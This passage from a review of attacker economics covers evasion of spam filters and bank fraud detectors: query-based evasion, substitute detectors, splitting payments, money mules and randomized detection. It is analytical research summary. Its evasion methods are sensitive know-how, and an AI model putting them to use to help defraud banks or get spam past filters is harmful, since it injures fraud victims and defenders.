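where c measures how far the edited message had moved from the original. The formula stands in for a spammer's need to keep the message persuasive. Participants earned $1 plus four cents for each point of their best score, so a best score of 57 paid $3.28 and a perfect one would have paid $5. Most did two tasks with different emails, for a total of 482.

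The filter looked for 500 words that were much more common in either spam or legitimate mail, and it classified about 91% of ordinary test messages correctly. Ke and colleagues randomly varied the filter's answers and the scoring without telling the participants. In some tasks the filter always gave its true answer, while in others it reversed one answer in ten. One scoring method penalized every changed word, while the other did not penalize synonyms or changes of one or two letters. The averages below are on a scale from 10 to 100, adjusted for the difficulty of each email.

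| Scoring | Reliable filter | One answer in ten reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Every change counts | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| Substitutes forgiven | 30.1 | 20.6 |
| Overall | 26.9 | 20.3 |

Unreliable answers cut the average score by about a quarter. The filter blocked 77% of attempts when it was reliable and 82% when it was not. Reversing answers should by itself have lowered the block rate, because most of the reversed answers were blocks. If participants had edited equally well in both groups, the unreliable filter would have blocked only about 72%. Assuming that the 82% refers to the answers participants received, about 90% of their messages would have failed against the reliable filter, so the share good enough to pass fell from 23% to about 10%.

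Participants seem to have drawn the wrong lessons from false answers. Each false answer increased the odds that the filter would block a later attempt by about half. They also experimented slightly less when the filter was unreliable, making 46 edits per attempt instead of 48.

Ke and colleagues recommend adding a small amount of noise to real filters, but warn that it reduces accuracy. The level they tested, which reverses one decision in ten, would be ruinous for a mail provider. The provider described at the beginning receives 600,000 legitimate messages and 400,000 spam messages a day. With that much noise, it would lose about 60,000 legitimate messages instead of 600, and deliver about 43,000 spam messages instead of 4,000. Bulk spammers who never study the filter would benefit enormously. It would be better to make the feedback unreliable without changing what happens to the mail, and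 Facebook's delayed and varying responses to spam have some of that effect.

Ke and colleagues also found that evasion was harder when the filter's list covered a larger share of the words in the original email. In their statistical model, increasing that share by ten percentage points roughly doubled the odds of a block. They concluded that trimming a filter's word list, which engineers often do to make the filter simpler and more reliable, may make it easier to evade. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the support for it is fairly weak because the filter used the same 500 words throughout and the ten emails they compared may have differed in other ways.

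Many participants made the message worse in a way that the score did not fully measure, so they could score well with a message that would have put off real victims. Synonyms accounted for less than 3% of their edits, and changes of a letter or two for over 45%. More than a fifth of the two-letter changes produced a string that was not in the dictionary, so many were probably deliberate misspellings. In the later test of phishing pages by Yuan and colleagues, people noticed typos more than any other disguise.

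#### Simulated evaders

Ke and colleagues modeled how people actually edit their messages, whereas theorists usually assume that a spammer finds the message closest to the original that still passes. For each word on the filter's list, they trained a classifier to predict whether a participant would change it in the next attempt, based on the previous two attempts, the scores, whether the filter had blocked them, and the participant's demographic details. Other classifiers predicted whether a participant who deleted a word would replace it.

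When run from the original email onwards, the model averaged a score of 29.9 against the reliable filter and 20.8 against the unreliable one, compared with 26.9 and 20.3 for people. More than 97% of its individual predictions were right, but a model that always predicted "no change" might also do well, because most of the 500 words do not appear in a short email and people leave most of the others alone. The match in average scores is better evidence, though it only shows that the model can imitate these participants in the conditions it learned from. Spammers with more practice and more money at stake could behave quite differently.

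### Whether people look for the best evasion

An attacker might search for the best possible disguise, settle for one that works, or give up. The participants in the experiment got better at passing the filter as they went on, but the messages that passed did not get noticeably closer to the original. This fits bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited information, time and skill and often settle for something good enough.

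People who valued their time would also behave this way. Raising the best score by ten points earned a participant 40 cents, which might not be worth several minutes of careful rewriting. Someone who stops improving a disguise for that reason is following the cost-benefit rule. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the payment and see whether people searched harder when a better disguise paid more.

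Participants also spent less time on an attempt after two blocked attempts in a row, and more time after their score had gone up. Ke and colleagues found this surprising, because a person who keeps failing seems to have more to think about. They suggest that success motivates people. But repeated failure also gives people reason to expect less from the next attempt, and so to spend less time on it. A spammer might give up on evasion for either reason, and you could not tell which from a filter's records.

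The contest is even less informative on this point. The third-placed contestant stopped on day 12, with a month to go, but that doesn't mean he was settling for a solution that worked. Once he had reached 70 points, continuing could not have improved his ranking, because his query count could only go up.

Neither test can show when people choose to evade a detector, because the participants were told to evade one. They also couldn't earn more by ignoring the filter and sending a million unchanged messages, as a spammer can.

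### Attackers who put off work

Field data on a related kind of attack suggest that criminals often keep using the tools they already have. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, studied attackers who break into large numbers of computers through software flaws, called vulnerabilities. To use a vulnerability, somebody has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An exploit takes a lot of work to write but little to reuse, and it gradually becomes less useful as owners update their software.

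In the model, an attacker who already has a working exploit puts off paying for another as long as

K / R > δ/(δ + λ) · Δθ.

Here K is the cost of the new exploit, R is the most it could earn, and Δθ is the additional share of computers it would reach. Owners fix the flaw at rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at rate δ. With invented values of 0.9 a year for λ, 0.1 for δ and 20% for Δθ, the right-hand side is 2%. If R is $1 million, the attacker waits unless the exploit costs less than $20,000. The attacker would never pay for a second exploit that reaches only the computers the first one already reaches, because its Δθ is zero.

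Allodi and colleagues tested this on more than two million records of successive attacks on customers of the security company Symantec. As the model predicts, the second attack most often used the same vulnerability as the first, in every type of software. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, they used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. An earlier study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit lasted about two years before attackers replaced it.

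An apparent exception supports the idea that effort was the reason. Attackers often used two vulnerabilities in the same version of Internet Explorer, which the model predicts they would avoid. But the published code for one exploit was little more than a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second had taken almost no effort to write.

The attackers in the model compare the cost of new work with the income it would add, which is the cost-benefit rule applied to the timing of an investment. The name "work-averse" is slightly misleading because it suggests that they are lazy. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the data could have other explanations, such as a shortage of people with the skill to write exploits or difficulty finding suppliers. They think busy underground markets make a skill shortage less likely, but they could not observe anyone writing an exploit.

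The study is also better evidence about breaking into computers than about evading detectors. Attackers can keep an exploit for years while repeatedly disguising the malicious program it delivers, and the model includes this disguising in a small running cost. The records contain only attacks that Symantec's software recognised, so if some attackers switched to new exploits that it missed, attackers as a whole would look more reluctant to change than they were.

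### Scammers who put people off on purpose

Scammers may send crude messages on purpose. In the advance-fee scam, a stranger promises a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. The story is so well known that people joke about it, yet in one online collection of such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argues that the scammers gain by being implausible.

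Sending the email costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies takes up a scammer's time. Many people who fall for a believable story will become suspicious before they pay. For the scammer, such a person is a false positive, somebody who looked like a victim and turned out not to be one. Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of corresponding with someone who never pays. Corresponding with everyone is profitable only if

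d > C / (G + C).

If each payer brings in $1,980 and each wasted correspondence costs $20, the scammer makes a profit only when more than one in 100 of the people who reply will pay. Herley thinks the share of payers among the public may be one in 10,000 or lower, so the scammer needs the email to discourage nearly everybody else from replying.

In a hypothetical case, a believable email draws 10,000 replies, and 40 of those people pay. The scammer gains $79,200 from them but wastes $199,200 worth of work on the others. An outlandish email draws only 500 replies, and 20 of those people pay, so the scammer gains $39,600 and wastes $9,600. The outlandish email finds half as many victims but earns $30,000, while the believable one loses $120,000.

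Herley's argument is about how people respond to scams, but it also affects how to interpret cases where scammers don't evade filters. A well-known scam story is presumably easier for a filter to recognise. But a scammer who rewrote it to get more messages delivered might attract more replies from people who are unlikely to pay, and so lose money even if the rewriting were free. Each message that got through would be worth less, as with phishing pages whose disguise makes visitors suspicious.

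Herley's argument is theoretical. He did not interview scammers or compare the income from different emails, and scammers may copy letters that have worked for others. He rejects stupidity as an explanation because the scam takes skill and inventiveness, but a scammer can be good at manipulating people without having worked out the best opening letter. A clearer test would be whether the letters become more believable as corresponding with victims takes less effort, for instance when software writes the replies.

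Herley allows for attackers who misjudge their prospects. Attackers have to learn by trial and error how common victims are and how to recognise them, and competitors have no reason to share what they know. In his example, an attacker believes that one person in 1,000 is a viable victim when the true figure is one in 10,000. The attacker also overestimates the gain from each victim fivefold, and thinks he can tell victims from others 99% of the time when he manages 90%. With these errors combined, he would take in almost 7,000 times less than he expected. Such errors are hardest to correct where victims are rarest, because the attacker has few successes to learn from.

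## Bank and card fraud

A spammer loses almost nothing when a filter blocks a message. When a bank stops a fraudulent payment, it usually also blocks the stolen card or freezes the hijacked account, so the fraudster loses something that took money or work to get. Fraudsters can make far fewer attempts than spammers, but a single success may bring in hundreds or thousands of dollars.

In an invented example, a fraudster has enough stolen account details for ten payments. Each payment that passes earns $1,000, and each one that the bank blocks costs $300. If 20% of payments pass, the average result is

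0.2 × $1,000 − 0.8 × $300 = −$40,

so the fraudster stays away. If evasion raised the pass rate to 60%, each attempt would earn $480 on average, and the fraudster could pay up to $4,800 for the improvement. The general formula values it at $5,200, but the first $400 only cancels a loss that the fraudster could have avoided by doing nothing.

Such a fraudster breaks even at a pass rate of L/(v + L), or 23% here. A detector can therefore make fraud unprofitable without catching all of it, but it can't make spam unprofitable this way for a spammer who loses nothing on blocked messages.

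Real card fraud involves smaller sums. The average loss was £158 per case in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body. Banks stopped £1.33 billion of card fraud and missed £595 million, so about 31% got through by value. If the same share of attempts succeeded and fraudsters kept the full value, they would break even if they lost about £70 on each blocked attempt. Other frauds take much more per success. Fake investments, for example, cost victims almost £15,000 per case.

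The risk of arrest probably adds little to what a fraudster loses when an attempt is detected. Britain's specialist police unit for payment crime has made 2,445 arrests since 2004, a little over 100 a year, while banks confirmed 4.06 million cases of fraud in 2025. Other police forces also make arrests, and one offender can commit thousands of frauds, but for most attempts the main loss is likely to be the card or the account.

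### Practising on a copy of the detector

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested how much a well-prepared fraudster could raise the share of frauds that get past a detector. A banking group gave them about a million real online payments, in two sets from 2012–13 and 2014–15. All were legitimate, so the researchers added artificial frauds they had designed with the bank's experts.

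The simulated fraudster can already make payments from a victim's account, for instance through malware, and has seen a month of the victim's past payments. The fraudster also has an old or leaked set of bank payments and uses it to train a substitute detector. The fraudster then tests each planned payment on the substitute and makes only those it accepts.

The researchers used this method because the usual ways of computing adversarial examples work poorly here. A bank's detector evaluates a payment partly by figures the bank calculates from the customer's history, such as total spending over the past 30 days. An attacker might compute the ideal values for these figures and then find that no real payment would produce them. In the simulation, the fraudster could freely choose only the amount and the time.

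The table shows results for a fraudster who knew nothing about the bank's detector. The ranges cover three attack plans: 20 payments of €2,500 per victim, 10 of €10,000, or 5 of €15,000.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasive payments missed | Victims for whom the bank caught at least one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
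| Active learning | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

Carminati and colleagues summarise their results as evasion rates of 60% to 100%, although a few individual results were as low as 45%. The detector made the most difference. Against the random forest, preparation raised the pass rate from 4% to about 60%. Against Banksealer, a system the bank used, preparation gained the fraudster little or nothing, because Banksealer already missed most ordinary frauds. This comparison is rough because the researchers tuned the other detectors but left Banksealer as the bank's analysts had set it, and because the fraudster made only 50–70% of the planned payments.

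Partial knowledge of the detector hardly helped the fraudster. The random forest missed 60–63% of fraudulent payments when the fraudster knew nothing, 57–59% when the fraudster had the bank's own training data, and 52–65% when the fraudster knew which figures the bank calculated. A fraudster following the cost-benefit rule would therefore not pay much for either kind of information.

With complete knowledge, the fraudster could skip every payment that the bank would have caught, which raised the pass rate to 100% but didn't always bring in more money. In the plan with five payments per victim, the fraudster stole €7.7 million from customers of a bank with a random forest, compared with €8.1 million with no knowledge. But when the fraudster knew nothing, the bank noticed something wrong for 68% of the victims. The knowledge was valuable because it let the fraudster avoid the loss from being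 caught, a benefit that the amount stolen doesn't measure.

Carminati and colleagues doubt that real fraudsters would find the method worthwhile, since bank data are hard to obtain and a good detector would probably expose them. If a bank notices 68% of attacks, a fraudster who robs three customers has about a 3% chance of going unnoticed all three times. But stolen money usually goes first to a money mule, someone who lets others move money through their account, so an organiser whose attack is noticed may lose a mule without facing prosecution.

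### When every probe is a payment

In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) explain why a fraudster with stolen cards can't use a common method of attacking image classifiers. In that method, the attacker submits thousands of slightly different versions of a picture, watches how the classifier responds, and uses the best version only at the end. With stolen cards, every query is a real payment, and the bank may block the card if the payment looks suspicious. The fraudster has a limited number of cards and has to make money from them while still learning what works.

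Card fraud is also easier than image attacks because a payment can look very odd to a person and still succeed. Human investigators see only the few payments that software rates most suspicious, whereas an altered picture generally has to look normal to people. Researchers who allow only small, invisible changes therefore impose a limit that card fraudsters do not face.

FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. For each card, the program chooses the details the fraudster controls, such as the amount, and gets a reward if the payment passes. It doesn't need stolen bank payment records or the cardholder's history. The researchers compared it with mimicry, which imitates a sample of genuine payments. The table gives the average share of payments that passed, including all the failures along the way.

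| Data and detector | Details the fraudster could not control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random forest | None | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Artificial, random forest | Card and shop histories | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Artificial, neural network | None | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Artificial, neural network | Card and shop histories | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
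| Real, random forest | Three quarters | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, neural network | Three quarters | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The neural networks did badly even though they were about as accurate as the random forests on ordinary fraud. The random forest did much better on the artificial data. In the more realistic case, where the fraudster neither knew nor controlled the histories of the card and the shop, 4,000 attempts were barely enough to improve on mimicry.

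In the first row, with the invented values of $1,000 per success and $300 per blocked payment, the fraudster would lose $31,500 on the first 300 payments while learning, then earn about $212,000 on the next 700. Reaching that profit would take hundreds of cards. A fraudster with only ten would run out first, but would make money from the start against the neural network.

The experiment probably overstates the attacker's success, because the detectors stayed the same through all 4,000 payments. Lunghi and colleagues argue that a fast attack could be over before a bank retrains its model. That may be true, but a bank can also stop a wave of fraud with a simple hand-written rule. They also cite earlier research in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's habits when they first used a stolen card. If so, real fraudsters prepare less than either simulation assumes.

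### Chip cards and online purchases

Fraudsters used to copy cards by reading the magnetic stripe and writing its data onto a blank card. Chips made copying much harder. In Britain, losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and UK Finance credits the longer decline since 2008 to chips. The remaining counterfeits are mostly used in countries where shops and cash machines still accept the stripe.

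A card's chip doesn't protect purchases made by typing in the card number. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City report that the rate of fraud on these "card-not-present" purchases rose significantly in many countries immediately after they introduced chips in the 2000s, a standard example of displacement.

The United States adopted chips later, mainly from 2015, but the Kansas City Fed (2025) found that the rate of card-not-present fraud on debit cards did not increase significantly right afterwards. Its explanation is that fraudsters could still use the magnetic stripe, so they had little reason to move to card-not-present fraud. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, found that the counterfeit fraud rate had not fallen on dual-message networks, one of the two main types of debit network, even though chips had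 become the normal way to pay in shops.

If online fraud had grown only because people shopped more online, the introduction of chips should not have mattered, and the fraud rate, which already accounts for growth in spending, need not have risen. The rule predicts that fraudsters will switch methods mainly where the old method is no longer profitable. Both cases fit that prediction, though the explanation for the American exception came after the fact.

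Other American figures are less clear. Slides from Talk About Payments' *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud 2012–2016*, based on a Federal Reserve survey of card networks, show that in-person fraud fell from 12.2 to 9.3 cents per $100 spent between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents. Remote fraud had already been growing, so the rise may not be displacement. For debit cards, Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026) reports that from 2021 to 2023, in-person fraud became less common on dual-message networks but more common on single-message networks, while the remote fraud rate continued to rise on both.

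### Tricking the customer

Banks responded to online fraud by asking for more proof of identity. Since 2020, European rules have required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. This usually means customers must give a second proof, such as a one-time passcode sent to their phone.

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), shows that the fraud rate for card payments was about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the extra check may not apply, than for domestic payments. Some of that gap must come from other differences between foreign and domestic payments, and the comparison doesn't show how large the gap was before the rules. For bank transfers, payments with the extra check had a higher fraud rate than those without it, probably because banks use the check mostly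 for large or risky transfers.

Fraudsters can avoid the check by persuading the customer to pass it for them. This is evasion in the broad sense, since the bank treats the payment as legitimate. According to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025), manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024, up sharply from the year before. Total payment fraud rose by 17% to €4.2 billion. The EBA (2025) concluded that the extra check still works against the frauds it was designed for, but that newer frauds often involve exempt payments or customers who approve them themselves.

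British figures cover a longer period.

| Losses in the UK | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £8.7m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchases with stolen card details | £432.3m | £452.6m | £423.5m |
| Transfers by criminals from hijacked accounts | £137.0m | £197.3m | £104.4m |
| Transfers that customers were tricked into making | No comparable data | £420.7m | £576.4m |

Since 2020, losses from hijacked accounts have almost halved, while losses from tricked customers have grown by more than a third. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, the security company BioCatch describes a similar change in methods. In its data from nine financial institutions, scam attempts rose by 62% in 2025, while fraud using malware or remote access to a victim's device declined. BioCatch sells fraud detection, so it benefits when fraud seems to be growing, but it has no obvious reason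 to exaggerate this decline. The decline also suggests that fraudsters are moving away from the kind of access that Carminati and colleagues' simulated attacker needed.

The mix of scams also shifted. Some scammers impersonate a bank, a solicitor or a company director to divert a payment to the wrong account. Banks can catch some of these scams by checking whether the payee's name matches the account, and losses from them fell by about £21 million in 2025. Other scammers sell fake goods or investments, or invent a romance. Their victims pay the person they mean to pay, so a name check does not stop these scams. Losses from them rose by about £113 million.

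Displacement can explain only part of that increase. Losses from fraud without the customer's authorisation also fell, by £41 million. But even if all the money no longer lost to the declining frauds had moved to the growing ones, it would account for little more than half of the rise. The timing is also uncertain, because UK Finance records a scam when the bank confirms it, and an investment scam may have begun years earlier.

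Refunding victims does not directly change the fraudster's calculation, because the criminal keeps the money either way. British banks have had to reimburse most victims of these scams since October 2024. According to the regulator, the PSR (2026), they rejected only 3% of claims because of a customer's carelessness in the year to March 2026. Reimbursement may still reduce fraud over time, because it gives banks a stronger reason to stop the payments.

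#### Whether displacement supports the rule

The cost-benefit rule predicts displacement when fraudsters have several methods to choose from, and the contrast between countries after the introduction of chips gives this prediction some real support. Most of the other evidence is consistent with displacement but doesn't establish it, because loss figures measure money and cases and don't show whether the same criminals switched methods. The totals could look the same if the gangs that copied cards had retired and unrelated groups had started selling fake investments, even if no fraudster had compared the two methods.

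The figures also leave out the attackers' costs. To test the rule properly, researchers would need to know what fraudsters paid for stolen card details or for staff to phone victims, and what they expected to earn from each method. Without those numbers, displacement is evidence that fraud responds to obstacles, but it is little evidence of whether individual fraudsters judge costs and benefits accurately.

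### Smaller payments, and more of them

A fraudster can also get a larger share of payments past the detector by stealing less at a time. Suppose a £500 payment passes 20% of the time and a £100 payment passes 80% of the time. If a blocked payment costs the fraudster £30, the larger payment earns slightly more on average, £76 compared with £74. If a blocked payment costs £50, the smaller payment earns more, £70 compared with £60. A higher loss per blocked payment can therefore lead fraudsters to make smaller payments rather than give up.

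The average loss from a remote purchase fraud on British cards fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million. UK Finance says that passcodes and similar checks reduced the average, although criminals get around them by tricking customers into revealing the codes. Fraudsters may have chosen smaller amounts to attract less attention, or banks may have stopped them sooner, but the figures don't show which.

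The pattern is different for investment scams, where the average number of payments per case rose from 2.4 to 3.8 between 2020 and 2025, while the average payment fell from about £5,500 to £3,900. The total per victim changed much less, from about £13,400 to £14,900. These figures are consistent with scammers trying to stay below a bank's limits, but also with scammers needing time to win a victim's trust, and UK Finance notes that these scams often begin with small payments.

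Money launderers, who disguise where criminal money came from, face a similar choice. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, model a launderer who weighs the value of the money moved against the expected penalty and the cost of adapting. The launderer sees which accounts the authorities have frozen and can respond by splitting payments or making them less often. If α is the number of pieces and β the share of the original frequency that remains, adapting costs

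(α − 1)² + (1 − β)².

In a simulation with artificial bank data, a money launderer split payments into 2.3 pieces on average when the detector used a fixed threshold. When the authorities gave more weight to early warnings and acted on them quickly, the average fell to 1.2 pieces. The launderer's adaptations reduced detection performance by about 14% under the fixed threshold and about 1% under the other policy.

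The launderer was simulated, and the result depends on a cost formula that the researchers assumed. Under that formula, splitting a payment in two costs one unit and splitting it in three costs four. If software could split payments at almost no extra cost, the simulated launderer would presumably split them much more. The model predicts that criminals split payments less when splitting no longer helps, but it is not evidence that they do.

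Splitting a theft into smaller payments can make it easier to detect. In Carminati and colleagues' simulation, the random forest detected 93% of attacks that used 20 small payments but only 68% of those that used five large ones, since every additional payment was another chance to catch the fraudster. Banksealer detected only 6% of the attacks that used small payments and 26% of those that used large ones. A fraudster who doesn't know which kind of detector a bank uses can't tell whether splitting will help.

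### Getting the money out

A fraudster who gets payments past a detector still needs somebody to receive the money. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) argues that this limits evasion. Both authors work for Grab, a Southeast Asian company that offers taxi rides and payment services. According to their "fraudster's trilemma", an organised group cannot operate on a large scale, keep its costs low and spread its takings over many recipients all at once.

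Fake accounts cost cents, and software can run thousands of them. But each recipient, whether a mule or a dishonest merchant, has to be recruited separately and may have to pass an identity check. The cost of dispersing the money among recipients therefore belongs to e, the rule's cost per attempt, which does not shrink as the operation grows. He and Loh conclude that large groups will reuse a small number of recipients.

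In one case from 2025, thousands of fake passengers used discount codes to pay for fictitious rides, and dishonest drivers collected the money from the ride-hailing company Grab. In another case that year, criminals loaded stolen card money onto fake accounts and spent it with fewer than ten dishonest merchants.

He and Loh looked for recipients, in this case drivers, whose customers were suspicious unusually often. Many honest passengers use discount codes, so if the researchers had blocked everyone who used one, only 16% of the blocked accounts would have been fraudulent. When they flagged only the code users whose drivers had unusually many such passengers, 91% of the flagged accounts were fraudulent, and they caught over 99% of the known fake accounts. On one day, these accounts were linked to just 84 drivers.

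If recruiting a driver cost $100 (an invented figure), using ten times as many drivers would have cost the group about $75,600 more. He and Loh point out that fraudsters can hide in other ways, such as mixing in honest customers, but that these cost money too. They therefore think a company could publish how such a detector works without making it cheap to evade.

The concentration was observed in both cases, but the reason for it is inferred. Most of the results come from applying the method to past records, so the fraudsters had no reason to spread the money more widely at the time. Grab started using the detector in December 2025, but the company had already suppressed the discount fraud by pausing some promotions, which removed the value of the attack. Large, concentrated frauds are also the easiest to notice, so a group that had spread its takings more thinly might never have become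 a case study.

The trilemma may be weaker where criminals can cash out without an identity check, such as through lightly regulated cryptocurrency services. He and Loh acknowledge this and treat the trilemma's extension to other platforms as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by comparing similar frauds in places where receiving accounts are cheap and places where they are expensive. If cost explains the concentration, fraudsters should use more recipients where accounts are cheap.

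## Mathematical models of an attacker who pays to evade

Since 2004, computer scientists have built models in which an attacker pays a cost for each change to a message, a page or a payment. A defender can use such a model to calculate the lowest cost at which an attacker could get past a detector, or to train a detector that costs more to evade. These costs correspond to e, the cost of evasion per attempt. Most of the models leave out the fixed cost, F, and the number of attempts it is spread over, so they apply best to an attacker who already has a method and is deciding whether to use it on one more item.

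### An attacker who knows everything

Dalvi and colleagues (2004) worked through two moves of a game between an attacker and a classifier, the part of a detector that assigns the labels. A classifier relies on features, measured properties of an item such as whether an email contains a certain word. The attacker pays to change some of these features and finds the best set of changes against an ordinary classifier. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) recount in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* that the defender then uses this model of the attacker to calculate better settings. For example, a spam filter might rate a message as more likely to be spam if it looks like known spam with one easily removed word missing.

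The attacker in this game knows the original classifier perfectly but cannot respond to the new classifier. Later researchers changed both assumptions.

### Finding a cheap evasion by asking

Lowd and Meek (2005) thought it was unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly. In *Adversarial Learning*, their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can send test messages to see which get through. They wanted to know whether such an attacker could find a low-cost evasion without an enormous number of queries.

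They assume that the spammer has an ideal message, the one he or she would send if there were no filter. Sending a different message x costs

a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i in the altered message, xᵢᴬ is its value in the ideal message, and aᵢ is the price of changing that feature by one unit. The minimum evasion cost is the lowest a(x) of any message that passes.

In an invented example with three words, a filter adds up the points for each word in a message and blocks any message that scores more than 4.

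| Word | Points | Price of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| pills | 3 | 5 |
| free | 2 | 1 |
| offer | 1.5 | 1 |

A message with all three words scores 6.5. Removing "pills" lowers the score to 3.5, which is low enough to pass the filter, but it costs 5 because readers no longer know what is for sale. Removing only "free" or only "offer" is not enough. Removing both lowers the score to 3 and costs 2, which is the minimum evasion cost, and it leaves in "pills", the word that adds most to the score. A spammer who would gain less than 2 from getting the message through should leave the message unchanged.

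This filter is a linear classifier, meaning that it adds up weighted features. If a linear classifier's features can take any value, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. In the example that would be "free", at 2 points, compared with 1.5 for "offer" and 0.6 for "pills". Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can find this feature efficiently and get as close to the minimum cost as they like.

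Yes-or-no features, such as whether a message contains a particular word, are harder. Finding the exact minimum cost is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for large problems. But Lowd and Meek showed that if every change costs the same, an attacker can always evade the detector for less than twice the minimum. The attacker undoes every unnecessary change and replaces two changes with one wherever possible. If all changes in the example cost the same, a spammer who had removed "free" and "offer" would do better to remove only "pills".

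Lowd and Meek simulated a spammer attacking two types of spam filter, which were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and had more than 250,000 features. The spammer knew only 23,000 English words, or 1,000 in some tests. The short lists worked almost as well as the long one, and they considered the number of queries to the filter reasonable. A spammer can therefore evade a filter without knowing most of its vocabulary. However, the test treated every word change as equally bad for the spammer, so it could not show whether the altered message would still sell anything.

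#### No need for a map

Lowd and Meek's attacker evades a linear classifier by reconstructing it. For more complicated classifiers, the number of queries needed for reconstruction can grow exponentially with the number of features. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) that an attacker can often skip the reconstruction, because they only need to find one item that passes and differs little from the one they originally wanted to send.

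Their result covers classifiers that divide all possible items into two groups, at least one of which is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its members stays inside the group. Linear filters qualify, and so do detectors that draw a sphere around normal behaviour and flag everything outside it. The attacker tracks the lowest cost at which evasion has succeeded so far and a cost below which no evasion exists, and repeatedly tests a value between them. If the two costs are 16 and 1, the attacker tests 4, and whatever the result, the higher cost is then only four times the lower one. Five such steps in total bring the attacker within 10% of the minimum. Each step may need many queries, but the total stays manageable as the number of features grows.

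Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses, can submit any combination of them, always gets a truthful answer, and faces a classifier that never changes. They also ignore the attacker's need to stay unnoticed. They did this to study a worst-case attacker, and few real attackers have these advantages. A Facebook spammer cannot tell which layer blocked a post, and a card fraudster may lose a card with every query.

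### Why a detector might decide at random

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) criticise Dalvi and colleagues' model for letting each side adapt only once. They look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

In this model, the attacker earns a reward R, which depends on the attack, and loses a fixed amount D if the detector flags the attack. The attacker keeps R even when caught. This assumption fits a malicious app that makes money until the app store removes it, but not a spam message that a filter blocks before anyone reads it. The defender gains whatever the attacker loses by being caught, but incurs a loss from false alarms.

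Suppose a fraudster can take $100, $200 or $300 in one payment. The bank reviews payments only after the money has gone, and a flagged payment costs the fraudster $400 in future income. For every fraudulent payment there are 100 honest ones: 60 of $100, 30 of $200 and 10 of $300. Each honest payment flagged costs the bank $8.

If the bank flags nothing, the fraudster takes $300. If the bank flags $300 payments, the fraudster switches to $200, and if it flags those too, to $100. Flagging every payment would cost the bank $800 in false alarms to gain $400, so it doesn't flag the $100 payments. But the rule against larger payments no longer catches anyone, so the bank might as well drop it, and the fraudster goes back to $300.

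The bank can end this cycle by flagging a random quarter of the $200 payments and half of the $300 payments. The fraudster can then expect $100 from any amount, since 200 − 0.25 × 400 and 300 − 0.5 × 400 both equal 100. The table assumes that the fraudster knows the bank's policy and chooses the most profitable response.

| Payments the bank flags | Fraudster's payoff | Cost of false alarms | Bank's total loss |
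|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| All of $300 | $200 | $80 | $280 |
| All of $200 and $300 | $100 | $320 | $420 |
| A quarter of $200, half of $300 | $100 | $100 | $200 |

In equilibrium the fraudster varies the amounts too, and chooses $200 three times as often as $300 because honest customers do. If the fraudster chose $300 more often than that, the bank would gain by flagging every $300 payment. Dritsoula and colleagues proved more generally that the defender should choose at random among thresholds on the attacker's reward, and that the attacker should imitate normal behaviour, but only among the attacks that pay best.

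The bank's randomness does much less harm than the false answers in Ke and colleagues' experiment, because the bank randomises only where fraud pays well and there are few honest customers. But to set the right probabilities, the bank has to know how much a fraudster loses by being detected. And a fraudster who makes only a few payments cannot tell a 25% risk from a 50% risk, so may not respond as the model predicts.

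### Swapping one feature for another

Lowd and Meek's formula assigns a high cost to removing an important word, but a spammer can often replace the word instead. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) proposed basing the cost of each change on the lowest-cost acceptable substitute, such as a synonym or a misspelling. If the spammer in the three-word example can misspell "pills" at a cost of 0.5, the minimum evasion cost falls from 2 to 0.5, and a defender who considered only removals would overestimate it fourfold.

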